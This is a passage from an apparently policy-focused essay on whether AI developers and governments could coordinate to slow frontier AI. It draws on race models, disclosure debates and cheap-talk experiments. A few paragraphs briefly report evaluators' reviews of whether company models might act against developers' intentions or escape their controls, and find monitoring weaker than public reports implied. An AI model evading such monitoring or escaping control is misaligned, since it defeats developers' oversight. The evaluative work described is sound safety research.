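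If each of the four companies had been waiting to learn whether the others would support a slowdown, this should have removed much of its doubt. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, drew that conclusion the same evening and dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, their statements were either an election-season trick or "just another bid for regulatory capture", an attempt to shape regulation to their own advantage.

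The dare is a reasonable test, but a company that really doubted its rivals could fail it. Supporting a slower pace in principle does not commit a company to anything, and Berkowitz noted that the companies had yet to agree on what "slow" meant. Amodei wrote that some kinds of coordination were legally difficult and would need government support. Not every American developer had joined in. Rendall and colleagues note that in August Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, had stressed the importance of measures that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

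China was the other obstacle. Amodei argued that democracies could slow only by as much as American companies were ahead of Chinese ones, because beyond that Chinese projects would overtake them and create a serious security risk. But this argument implies that American companies could slow together until they had used up their lead. At Davos, Amodei had been confident that he and Hassabis could work things out between themselves if China were not a factor. China was not a factor in a slowdown shorter than the American lead, yet by early December their two companies had announced no joint limit on their speed.

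Their public releases did not suggest a slowdown either. By mid-November, Epoch AI was testing new flagship models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. This does not prove that neither slowed, because a company can keep releasing models while it holds back the next generation. But people outside the companies, including rivals deciding whether to follow, had little sign of any restraint.

In the second part of the essay, published in November, Amodei outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a controlled pace for the frontier as a whole. The speed limits would include a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model could help build the next, and the government might also gain the power to block training or releases, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google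 DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). Amodei added that Anthropic had taken first steps towards following the principles voluntarily.

*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) described a chilly reception outside Anthropic. But other leading companies were asking for something similar. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported on December 2 that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all called for strict limits on the same day. OpenAI's leaders wanted companies to prove that their safety measures worked before building smarter systems.

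### Would companies that wanted restraint have lobbied for it?

Before the events of 2026, a participant in an online debate about slowing AI argued that if AI companies preferred joint restraint and raced only because they had to, they would go as fast as they could while lobbying for measures to slow everyone. The participant saw no such lobbying and concluded that the companies might not want a much slower pace.

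By the end of 2026, the companies were doing almost exactly what the test required. Their leaders had asked for international tools to control the pace, mandatory waits between models and government power to stop them, while they kept releasing new models. The absence of lobbying is no longer a reason to think they prefer an unrestricted race.

The other side of the debate had predicted that company leaders who took powerful AI seriously would want a year or two for safety testing if competition allowed it, though most would not want a permanent ban. This fits the record well, since Amodei asked for roughly that much time and opposed a general pause. Leaders who call for a slower pace may therefore sincerely want joint restraint and still reject a long halt.

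A company can pass the test even if doubt about rivals is not the main obstacle. A developer in a prisoner's dilemma would also lobby for a law, because a law can punish cheating, and then look for ways around it. The test separates companies that want an unrestricted race from those that would prefer a slower one for everybody, but it cannot show which companies would keep their word.

### How far to trust the companies

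When nobody expects the others to slow, a developer gives up little by promising to slow if everyone else does. For the developer that puts the probability of danger at 0.1, keeping the promise if its rival slowed would lower its payoff by 10, from 5 for racing alone to −5 for slowing too. If it sees only a 5% chance that the rival will slow, making the promise lowers its expected payoff by 0.5, whereas slowing alone beside a racing rival would lower its payoff by 20. A developer could make such a promise for the good publicity without ever expecting to have to keep it.

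Developers can also withdraw their promises. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outside observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments in February, and that some concluded that no AI company's safety promises were worth anything. The change fits the view that rivals are the obstacle, since Anthropic gave up a promise to stop alone and kept promises that depend on others. But it dropped the pledge before the pledge had put it at any disadvantage. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which one developer paused while others raced ahead, had "not yet arisen".

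In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political scientist Dave Karpf (2026) takes the argument about commercial motive further. He accepts that Amodei believes what he writes but argues that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic, which was winning the race at the time and had already adopted many of the practices it wanted the government to require. He added that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling shares to the public. Anthropic went ahead with the sale in November.

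The responses of Anthropic's competitors count against the narrowest version of this charge, because Musk and Altman would have had little reason to support a plan whose main effect was to keep Anthropic in front. But all of these companies could gain from rules that kept out newcomers. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) raised this possibility in response to VandeHei and Allen, who had concluded that the companies trusted neither themselves nor each other. A mandatory wait between model generations would be an odd way to keep out newcomers, since it would hurt most the companies that rely most on their own models for research. Expensive mandatory audits would suit established companies much better.

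Altman's decision to keep OpenAI private is harder to dismiss than a promise, because it delayed a chance to raise money. But companies delay share sales for many reasons, and Altman had an interest in presenting the decision as responsible.

The sums at stake make the incentives explanation hard to rule out. Karpf notes that Anthropic was telling investors its products could eventually serve a market worth $30 trillion, and Axios reported that about 40% of the US stock market was tied to expectations about AI. In the worked example, if the gain from racing past a rival that has slowed rises from 15 to 60, the probability of danger must reach 0.65, rather than 0.20, before any amount of trust justifies slowing. Someone who thinks the danger is more likely than not could then sincerely ask for a law and still race ahead if a rival slowed.

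A rival's pace can be both a real constraint and a convenient excuse. Companies cite it most plausibly to explain why they will not stop for long alone. The explanation is least plausible when a company has a lead, when the step would require little sacrifice, or when the rivals it names have publicly agreed to move with it. By those standards, doubt about rivals explains why no leading company has promised a long pause by itself. It is a weaker explanation for why the companies that agreed with each other in September had not announced even a short joint slowdown by December.

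The companies that have asked for a slower pace seem to be held back by either doubt about rivals or incentives, rather than by doubt about the danger. Their leaders already say that the evidence justifies slowing, so further proof would mostly confirm what they believe. There is not yet evidence to show which of the two holds them back, because no leading developer has watched a rival slow for long and had to decide whether to follow.

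### The White House

President Trump reacted to the September plan roughly as someone who doubts the danger would. He blamed "very negative forces" for raising exaggerated concerns, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Basu (2026) wrote in *Washington's AI paralysis* that Trump had "zero interest in hand-wringing about dystopian risks" and that agreement on federal regulation was almost unimaginable that year.

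Trump and his allies also gave reasons that fit the other explanations. Trump declared that whoever wins AI wins, which describes a large prize, and a large prize favours racing even when the rival stops. Sacks and other influential technology industry figures argued that a slowdown would let adversaries without such scruples catch up, which is an argument about rivals. Leavy (2026) makes both arguments in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. He thinks a country can win either by reaching superintelligence first or by supplying the free models on which everyone else builds, and that Amodei's plan would damage America's chances of both.

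These reasons can all be sincere, but they would affect the decision differently. If China stopped and the United States could verify it, a president who thought the danger was exaggerated would still see no reason to stop, because he would expect even a joint delay to do more harm than good. If clear evidence convinced the administration of the danger while China's intentions stayed unknown, the administration might still race, but it would have a reason to seek an agreement, which it largely lacks now. Doubt about the danger is therefore the first obstacle in Washington, though removing it might not be enough.

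The administration's actions support this reading, because it has acted when the danger became concrete. In April, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. Axios reported that this pushed the administration into an unprecedented role as the industry's gatekeeper. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed in September, after further incidents over the summer. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general.) Amodei wrote that the accord encouraged industry-wide steps similar to Anthropic's decision to admit outside evaluators. In December, the White House said that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to Reuters.

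Safety teams and auditors can find problems, but they do not limit how fast a company advances. A government unsure about the danger might well choose such measures, because they produce information without doing much harm to American competitiveness. They could also satisfy public demand for action without much effect on the companies.

Congress was more divided. Some members pleaded with the House speaker to keep the chamber in session to deal with AI, Berkowitz reported, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to make the most advanced AI illegal. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that the industry's warnings were running into political intransigence. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reported that by late October, lawmakers and White House officials were coming to see the industry's leaders as a political liability. Some of this resistance comes from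 party politics and dislike of those leaders, which better evidence about AI or China might not change.

Distrust of the companies also affects how officials judge the danger, because much of the evidence about self-accelerating progress comes from inside the companies. Outsiders who doubt the companies' promises because of their commercial interests have the same reason to doubt this evidence. If Sacks is right that the companies' warnings are a bid for regulatory capture, the warnings are weak evidence of danger. Anthropic had already found in February that ambiguous tests persuaded few people outside the company, and people who suspect its motives will demand even clearer results.

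### Beijing and the talks with Washington

China's official language gives more weight to control than Trump's does. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. In its account of the talks, China said that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", Catherine Thorbecke reported in December. Trump said that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks mentioned this agreement, according to Voice of America.

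The phrase about human control could mean that China's leaders take seriously the risk of losing control of advanced AI. It could also refer mainly to weapons or to the state's control over companies and information, or it could be diplomatic language that nobody would oppose. It does not commit China to limiting how fast its developers work. As evidence of what China would do if the United States slowed, the phrase is about as strong as an American company's conditional promise, and probably weaker, because nobody has stated a condition under which China would slow.

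After a state visit in September, the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomed the hotline and the encouragement of further cooperation. Two governments that wanted to avoid accidents and misunderstandings would set up such a line even if both intended to keep racing. The hotline shows that both believe AI poses some danger, perhaps from a rogue system or a misread cyberattack, but not that either thinks the danger justifies a slowdown.

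Whether China is aiming for superintelligence matters as much as whether it fears superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues interpret the evidence as showing that China is not yet determined to race towards it. They also expect policymakers in general to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction as long as they lack concrete evidence and experience of it. If China's leaders think this way, they are neither racing towards superintelligence nor worried about it, and doubt about American restraint is not the reason Chinese developers continue.

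The spread of Chinese models offers some support for this view. Leavy reports that people downloaded Qwen, a free Chinese model, three billion times in six months. A country that mainly wants the world to adopt its models doesn't need to reach superintelligence first. But Chinese companies could pursue both aims, and widespread adoption could help pay for more ambitious research.

Berkowitz observed in September that nobody in China was having the same second thoughts as the American executives. People who expect China to race can read this as a lack of concern about safety, but it could also mean that Chinese developers did not believe they were close to anything dangerous. In the first case, an American slowdown would give China a chance to win, while in the second, China might still catch up but would not intend to go much further. The public evidence does not show which explanation is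 right, so an American company or official who names China as the reason to race is relying on an uncertain interpretation.

### Why the answer differs between companies and states

The leading American companies say that they want limits and that only governments can impose them on everyone. The obstacle for them is doubt about rivals, their own incentives, or both. A law could help in each case, because it would assure a company willing to slow down that its rivals must do the same, and it would restrain a company that was unwilling. But the government that would have to pass the law is not convinced that the danger is great enough, and without a law the companies continue to doubt that their rivals would slow down.

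A company can also be surer that its competitors would obey a law than a government can be that its rival would keep an agreement, because an American court can punish an American company but no court can make China comply. The companies' problem with each other is therefore easier to solve than either country's problem with its rival, which is roughly what Amodei claimed at Davos. But solving the companies' problem depends on a president who sees the contest mainly as one between countries.

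If stronger evidence convinced the US government of the danger, its decision would depend more on whether it expected China to slow too. In the worked example, an administration that puts the probability of danger at 0.03 would not slow, whatever it expected of China. If its estimate rose to 0.6, it would slow only if it saw at least a one-in-three chance that China would too. It would then face the problem that American AI companies say they already face, but it would have no higher authority to appeal to.

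## Would publishing more about AI progress help rivals slow together?

The companies doing AI research hold most of the evidence that AI is speeding it up. If they published more of it, rivals might come to agree about the danger and slow down together. But rivals would also learn more about who is ahead, and in some models of technology races that knowledge makes a disaster more likely.

### What publication adds to private knowledge

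Suppose the two developers in the worked example both put the probability of danger at 0.15. One of them then finds strong evidence that its research is self-accelerating and raises its estimate to 0.6. It would now slow if it thought there was at least a 33% chance that its rival would too. But the rival hasn't seen the evidence, and at 0.15 it would keep racing even if it were certain that the first developer would slow. The first developer can work this out, so it keeps racing too, even though it now thinks the danger is more likely than not.

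If the first developer publishes the evidence and the rival finds it convincing, both estimates rise to 0.6. No assurance could have persuaded the rival to slow before, but now, like the first developer, it needs only a 33% chance that the other will slow. The first developer also has a reason to think the rival might slow. Keeping the evidence private would have neither effect.

Each developer also has to know that the other has seen the evidence. If the rival learned of it through a leak that the first developer didn't know about, the first developer would still expect the rival to race. A report that the whole field reads and argues about brings the evidence much closer to common knowledge than a private message does. It still wouldn't guarantee a slowdown, because two developers convinced of the danger could each think the other has only a 20% chance of slowing.

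Published evidence may also fail to convince the rival. If its estimate rose only from 0.15 to 0.19, the rival would still race. Good evidence that research had hit a bottleneck would lower both developers' estimates and give them a reason to carry on.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) of METR argues for publication on practical grounds. Cotra writes that companies learn about each other's work mainly from public documents, because sharing details privately with a competitor is socially and legally difficult. Attempts at private sharing between laboratories have met the same difficulties. Publication also brings in outside scientists, who would suffer from a catastrophe but have much less to gain from speed than company employees do.

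METR's November assessment of Anthropic suggests that publication can change minds. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports that it led many people to expect faster progress. One researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, while METR estimated about two times. People's surprise at the assessment surprised Mowshowitz, because company leaders had been saying much the same for months. Apparently some readers believed an outside evaluator when they had not believed the companies. There is no public sign that any rival developer changed its plans as a result.

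### News about who is ahead

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman set out the main objection to publishing more about AI progress in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In their model, teams racing to build AI can move faster by neglecting safety. When losing to a rival is bad enough, teams that know each other's capabilities can take more risk than teams that know only their own.

*Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) generalises this model. Each of two states has a research capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its technology will work without a disaster. A state's performance is its capability minus its safety level. Higher performance gives a state a better chance of winning, and only the winner deploys the technology. A disaster gives both states 0. If the winner's technology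 works safely, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − η, where η measures the enmity between them, so at an enmity of 0.9 the loser gets 0.1.

How much a lead matters depends on a parameter that Emery-Xu and colleagues call decisiveness, or m. The state with the better performance wins with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−m × lead)).

A performer with a lead of 0.1 wins 55% of the time if m is 2, 65% if m is 6 and 88% if m is 20. Armstrong and colleagues' model is the extreme case, in which the better performer always wins.

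Emery-Xu and colleagues then vary what the states know. Each state knows its own capability but not its rival's when information is private, and knows both when information is public. They also consider states that don't know even their own capability.

The extreme case shows most clearly why information can help or harm. With private information, a state with capability x chooses a safety level of x / (1 + η). With public information, the more capable state chooses its lead in capability divided by η, up to a maximum of 1. The more capable state wins either way. If it has a capability of 1 and enmity is 0.9, these formulas give the following risks:

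| Rival's capability | Risk of disaster, private information | Risk of disaster, public information |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 47% | 89% |
| 0.5 | 47% | 44% |
| 0.1 | 47% | 0% |

A leader that cannot see its rival's capabilities has to choose one level of safety for all the rivals it might be facing. If it can see them, it gives up nearly all its safety to stay in front when the rival is close behind, but can be completely safe when the rival is far behind. In this example, revealing capabilities reduces the risk only if the gap is larger than about 0.47.

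The average effect depends on how often rivals turn out to be close. If capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2, the same formulas give an average risk of 38% with public information and 30% with private. If they fall between 0 and 1, the figures are 63% and 65%, so publicity makes little difference.

When luck plays a larger part in who wins, giving up safety improves a state's chances less, so states take fewer risks. The change is greatest among close rivals who know they are close, because they were giving up the most safety. The parameter m is higher when luck matters less. In the main simulation, where enmity is 0.9 and capabilities range from 0 to 1.44, public information is riskier than private information when m is above about 6 and safer when m is below that.

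In the model, states that don't know any state's capability, even their own, never face more risk than states that know only their own. A state that doesn't know whether it is ahead or behind can't tell whether cutting corners would help it. Taken literally, this means a developer could increase the risk just by measuring its own progress, before publishing anything. But Emery-Xu and colleagues treat total ignorance as a limiting case, and no developer with benchmark scores is in that position.

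They illustrate both effects of publicity with examples from the Cold War. In the late 1950s the US Air Force thought the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the belief by boasting about production. The United States hurried to build its own, then learned in 1961 that the Soviet Union had 4 missiles to its 40. By contrast, the launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, in 1957 revealed a close contest, and President Eisenhower gave new priority to an American satellite programme that had been drifting.

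Emery-Xu and colleagues chose both cases to illustrate the model, so neither tests it. The missile race also involved deception, which the model leaves out even though it allows for states that lack information. Khrushchev's boast is a reminder that a developer's claims about its own progress can start a race even when they are false.

### Applying the race model to AI

The states in this model already know exactly how dangerous the technology is at every level of safety. They can't learn anything about the danger from news about capabilities, so the model leaves out the main benefit of publication. The worked example includes that benefit, but its developers are identical, so none of them can learn that a rival is close. A real disclosure would inform developers about both the danger and their rivals' progress. It seems most likely to help where developers already know roughly where they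 stand but disagree about the danger, and most likely to harm where they agree about the danger and each wrongly thinks it has a comfortable lead.

Nobody outside the companies knows how close the leaders are, because each has AI systems it hasn't released. The gap between American and Chinese developers is probably larger than the gap between the leading American ones. If so, the model implies that publicizing capabilities would do more good between the two countries than within the American industry.

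However, in the extreme case with enmity at 0.9, a state that knows it is hopelessly behind still chooses a safety level of only 0.1. Publicity makes the leader careful, but the laggard's carelessness does no harm only because the laggard never deploys anything. Emery-Xu and colleagues also examine races in which the loser's tests can cause a disaster, and find them more dangerous whatever the states know. These races are closer to the situation of AI developers, who test and use their models long before anyone has won. If the laggard's safety counted for as much as the leader's and neither changed its choices, the risk in the bottom row of the table would be 45% instead of zero.

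Evidence of self-acceleration could also make the race look more decisive. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect states to see a race as more decisive when they think research will be fast and its results predictable. They cite the atomic bomb as an example. American scientists published important results on fission while a bomb's feasibility was in doubt, and the government spent heavily once success looked likely. A report that AI research had doubled in speed might persuade a developer that a lead of a few months would be decisive, even if the report did not reveal who was ahead. Roussel and colleagues similarly find that certainty about feasibility encourages racing.

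Emery-Xu and colleagues leave agreements out of their model and suggest studying them next. If rivals can base their restraint on what they see each other do, publishing more about AI progress has a use that the model cannot capture.

### What companies must report, and what they choose to

Laws that apply to frontier developers mostly cover risk assessments and incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that covers catastrophic risks from models used inside the company. They must also send summaries of their assessments of those risks to the state. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, requires developers to publish safety plans and promptly report serious incidents. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists the ability to automate AI research as a possible source of systemic risk,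 and companies that sign it report on their models to the EU's AI Office.

None of these rules, as adopted, requires a standard figure for how much AI speeds up a company's research. The California summaries and the European reports are also largely confidential. They could help an official decide whether to act, but they can't show one developer what another has learned.

What the public knows therefore depends on what each company chooses to publish. Anthropic has published the share of its code that Claude writes, the share of research that Claude leads, and estimates of the overall speed-up. According to Mowshowitz, its September documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on automated research. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company still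 rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence because its models had become too capable for its best tests.

Researchers want more specific measures, such as Epoch AI's proposed task-by-task scores. Another possible measure is the date each model becomes available to most of a developer's employees. According to Brinsa, this was one of the most useful facts METR obtained at Anthropic, since it puts unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones.

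That date could help settle whether progress had jumped once or changed pace permanently. Mowshowitz points out that, from public models alone, one could argue that Claude Mythos was a single leap and the pace was otherwise unchanged. That argument no longer works once the unreleased models are included, and the estimated speed-up on Anthropic's benchmark index rises from about 1.7 to 1.9 times. Rivals would learn a good deal from a list of dates and scores about how far ahead Anthropic was, but very little about how it trained the models.

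### How much outsiders could judge in 2026

METR reviewed several of Anthropic's risk assessments during the year, and its reviews show how much readers of only the public versions missed. METR wrote that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. METR then expected Anthropic to revise the public text, so an outside reviewer with access to private material could at least improve what everyone else saw.

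The October review covered a different part of the August report, on whether Anthropic's models might act against the company's intentions and cause a catastrophe. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the internal version. Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic said, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do worse, rather than because of the company's safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

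The internal version included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and those examples led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public report would therefore have been roughly right about the overall risk but would have trusted the safeguards too much. That mistake would matter more as models became more capable, since limited capabilities were the main reason to think the risk was low.

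The public version of the same report also stated more firmly than the private one that Anthropic's research had sped up by a factor of less than two. According to Brinsa, METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The difference is small, but Anthropic's own policy begins to impose extra obligations at about two, so rivals and officials had a particular interest in knowing how close the figure was.

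Companies seem to find evidence about research speed harder to share than evidence about misbehaviour. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might escape their developers' control. The companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from a few exceptions that METR marked in the text. The review by Jurkovic and colleagues had no redactions either, though Anthropic could have vetoed it. But when METR studied research speed in its November assessment, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. Bot Mutiny lists the missing material as intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

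Proof of self-accelerating progress is the evidence companies most want to keep secret, which makes it hard to use to persuade rivals. Evidence that agents have escaped their controls is easier to publish and might persuade people just as well.

### Can disclosure hide the competitive position?

A disclosure can help competitors by showing them how to go faster or where they stand. According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the company's redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them by arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to speed up.

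The reason is self-serving, but the race model gives it some support. When know-how reaches a follower, the leader's advantage shrinks and the risk of disaster rises. In the extreme case with enmity at 0.9, a leak that cut the leader's advantage from 0.45 to 0.18 would raise the risk from 50% to 80%.

*Plan A*, a proposal by the AI Futures Project, would remove nearly all such secrets. The United States and China would let each other see all their AI research and then negotiate over anything that looked dangerous. In *Total research transparency would be nice*, Cotra (2026) argues that this would make rules much easier to write and enforce, because outsiders could see the research. This openness would also eliminate extremely valuable trade secrets and much of America's lead over China. In the extreme case of the race model, where the better performer always wins, two rivals who know they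 are equal and have no agreement invest nothing in safety. *Plan A* avoids this by making openness part of a deal to regulate AI jointly, but openness without the deal could be worse than secrecy.

More modest schemes would publish a conclusion and withhold the details. An assessor could report the average speed-up across several companies instead of each company's own figure. With only a few companies, an average hides less than it seems to. If four companies average 1.6 and one of them knows that its own figure is 1.2, it can work out that the other three average 1.73 and that it is falling behind. If the danger comes from the most advanced system, any warning about it will reveal something about the leading company. A statement that at least one company has passed an agreed level would reveal less than an average, but every company below that level would still learn that another was above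 it.

Delaying a report hides more, because a competitor's position several months ago is a poor guide to its position today. But delay also makes the warning late. If progress were twice as fast as before, a report held back for six months would leave out as much progress as used to take a year. Shorter delays are feasible. Anthropic's August report appeared about a month after the date it covered, and METR's four-company report appeared about nine weeks after the end of the period it covered.

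A trusted assessor can see everything and publish only what rivals need to know about the danger. METR has been moving towards this role. In September, METR (2026) checked how well Claude Mythos 5.1 could do AI research, relying mainly on what Anthropic gave it, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and one interview. Anthropic could also edit METR's summary. In October, six METR staff began working with nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk team, and Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*).

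The less evidence an assessor can publish, the more readers have to trust its judgement. Bot Mutiny reports that one member of METR's team for the November assessment had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that METR acknowledged it could lose access in future for criticising redactions. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. To its credit, METR disclosed all of this. Cotra argues that assessors should publish as much of their evidence as they can, because otherwise nobody can tell a rigorous investigation from a friendly one.

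A rival has to trust the assessor as well. American companies that have given METR access can judge how it works, and they might accept its finding about a competitor without seeing the data. No Chinese company took part in the four-company report. Chinese developers would have to accept an American nonprofit's conclusions about an American company that had removed most of the evidence. They could reasonably wonder whether the report of a speed-up was meant to warn them or to promote the company.

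## Would knowing more about rivals' intentions and conduct help?

Two developers that agree about the danger may both keep racing because neither expects the other to slow. Each can learn about the other by listening to its promises or watching what it does. In laboratory experiments, promises often work well among people who already want to cooperate, but they can fail badly in groups where one holdout spoils the result for everyone. When rivals have a reason to lie, their conduct usually gives better evidence than their promises do. But in one recent model, finding out somewhat sooner that a rival has stopped makes the race harder to end.

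### When a promise deserves belief

The economists Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin proposed two tests for cheap talk. A promise is self-committing if the speaker would want to keep it once the listener believed it. It is self-signalling if the speaker would want the listener to believe it only when it was true.

In the worked example at the start, a promise to slow is self-committing whenever the probability of danger, q, is above 0.20, because a developer that expects its rival to slow does better by slowing too. But the promise is never self-signalling. A developer that secretly intends to race gains 15 if it persuades its rival to slow, so sincere and insincere developers would make the same promise. The game theorist Robert Aumann raised this objection about a similar game, conjecturing that an agreement to cooperate "conveys no information about what the players will do" (quoted in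 Charness 2000, *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*).

Duffy and Feltovich (2000), in *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?*, ran an experiment comparing stated intentions with information about past conduct. In each of 13 sessions, 20 people, mostly students, played ten rounds of three games, with a new partner every round. In some sessions, one player in each pair announced what they intended to do. In others, one player in each pair saw what their partner had done in the previous round with someone else. In the rest, players got neither.

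One of the games was a stag hunt, a coordination game with a safe option. If both players cooperated, each got 70 points, but a player who cooperated alone got 10. A player who chose the safe option got 55 whatever the other did. Cooperating was therefore worthwhile only for a player who thought the other was at least 75% likely to cooperate. The other games were a prisoner's dilemma and a game of chicken.

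| | No information | Promise | Past action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt: players who cooperated | 61% | 84% | 76% |
| Stag hunt: pairs that made the same choice | 51% | 84% | 67% |
| Stag hunt: signals that matched the sender's choice | – | 89% | 80% |
| Prisoner's dilemma: players who cooperated | 22% | 40% | 40% |
| Prisoner's dilemma: signals that matched the sender's choice | – | 63% | 72% |
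| Chicken: players who cooperated | 54% | 56% | 63% |
| Chicken: signals that matched the sender's choice | – | 54% | 67% |

In the stag hunt, 92% of the players who promised to cooperate did so, and 98% of those who received such a promise cooperated in return. In the prisoner's dilemma, about half of the players who promised to cooperate did so, compared with 63% of those whose partner had seen them cooperate before. Promises were therefore a better guide than past conduct in the stag hunt, where players had no reason to lie, but a worse one in the prisoner's dilemma, where they did. There were only three to five sessions of each kind, so some of the differences could be due to chance. In the stag hunt, for instance, pairs matched significantly more often with promises than with no information, but not significantly more often than with past actions.

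The stag hunt result is probably too hopeful for AI. A player who chose the safe option got 55 points whatever anyone else did, so had nothing to gain by deceiving them, whereas a developer that keeps racing gains a lead if its rival believes a false promise. Outsiders also can't tell whether the leading companies are in a coordination game or a prisoner's dilemma. Until they can, a company's record is safer evidence than its promises. Bracht and Feltovich tested both kinds of evidence in a trust game, in which an investor hands money to someone who can share the proceeds or keep them. Seeing that person's previous decision raised cooperation substantially, but hearing a promise had little effect.

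Promises and conduct can also contradict each other. In *Words, Deeds and Lies*, a follow-up experiment by Duffy and Feltovich, players received a promise and also saw the sender's previous action. Outcomes improved when the two agreed and got worse when they conflicted. Developers faced such conflicting signals in late 2026, when rivals endorsed a slower pace but kept releasing new models.

### Groups that one holdout can spoil

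The minimum game resembles a race in which the danger depends on the most capable system, because each player's earnings depend on the lowest number anyone in the group chooses. In *The effects of costless pre-play communication*, Blume and Ortmann (2007) had 108 people play it in groups of nine for eight rounds. Each player chose a number from 1 to 7. Each earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1. A player who chose 7 when somebody else chose 1 earned only $0.10.

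Choosing 7 instead of 1 therefore gained a player 60 cents if all eight others chose 7, and lost the player 60 cents if any of them chose 1. If players considered only those two choices, 7 was better for a player who saw at least a 50% chance that all the others would choose it. If the others decided independently, each would need about a 92% chance of choosing 7 to make that happen. With only one other player, a 50% chance would be enough.

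In eight of the twelve groups, every player sent a number as a message before each round, and everyone saw how many players had sent each number. About 80% of players chose 7 in the first round, with or without messages. But in three of the four groups without messages, one player chose 1, and the others soon lowered their numbers too. By the last round, none of these four groups had a majority choosing 7, compared with six of the eight groups with messages. A difference this large would arise by chance about 6% of the time.

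The other two groups with messages show how talk can fail. One fell to the worst outcome, and the other settled around 4 and 5. Many of their players announced 7 and then chose a lower number, until the messages meant little. Players in one group with messages earned an average of $3.90 over the eight rounds, less than in any group without them. Players who trust a promise that others then break can end up worse off than if nobody had said anything.

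Still, messages in this game were not self-signalling, since every player wanted the others to choose high numbers whatever they intended to choose themselves. Aumann's reasoning suggests the messages should have been useless, but most groups used them successfully. Blume and Ortmann also tried a game in which earnings depended on the group's median choice, so one player choosing a low number could not ruin the result. Seven of eight groups with messages ended with a majority choosing 7, compared with two of eight groups without messages.

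Talk seems to need the support of incentives to produce cooperation. In *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty* (2021), groups of four played a repeated game. When there was a 75% chance of another round, letting the players chat beforehand raised cooperation from almost nothing to almost complete. When the chance was 50%, the prospect of future cooperation was only just valuable enough to deter cheating, and groups that chatted still found it hard to cooperate.

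The effect of communication also varied in other experiments. According to *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), chat raised cooperation in one experiment by 48 or 57 percentage points, depending on how much a player lost by cooperating alone. Another experiment found no gain from promises in a fixed format among strangers who could monitor only their group as a whole.

In the worked example, a developer with q at 0.6 loses 40 by racing past a rival that has slowed, so a sincere conversation might be enough to get both to slow. When q is just above 0.20, the loss is close to zero, and talk would probably achieve little. Talk may also become less effective as the race nears its end, since there is less future cooperation left to protect.

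### Should every rival make a promise?

If two developers each fear being the only one to slow down, both need reassurance, so promises from both should help more than a promise from one. Blume and Ortmann cite an earlier experiment by Russell Cooper and colleagues that found this in a two-player coordination game. Somewhat more pairs reached the best outcome when one player made a promise, and almost all did when both players made promises.

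The advantage can disappear when the players want different agreements. In *Communicating in a Coordination Game with Private Information* (Cabrales, Drouvelis and colleagues, 2025), 144 students played 20 rounds of a game in which two players earned nothing unless they made the same choice. One player preferred that both choose X, and the other that both choose Y. The player who got their way earned 1 point. The player who gave way earned 0.65 or 0.9, and only that player knew which. Before choosing, both players, one of them or neither could announce this value.

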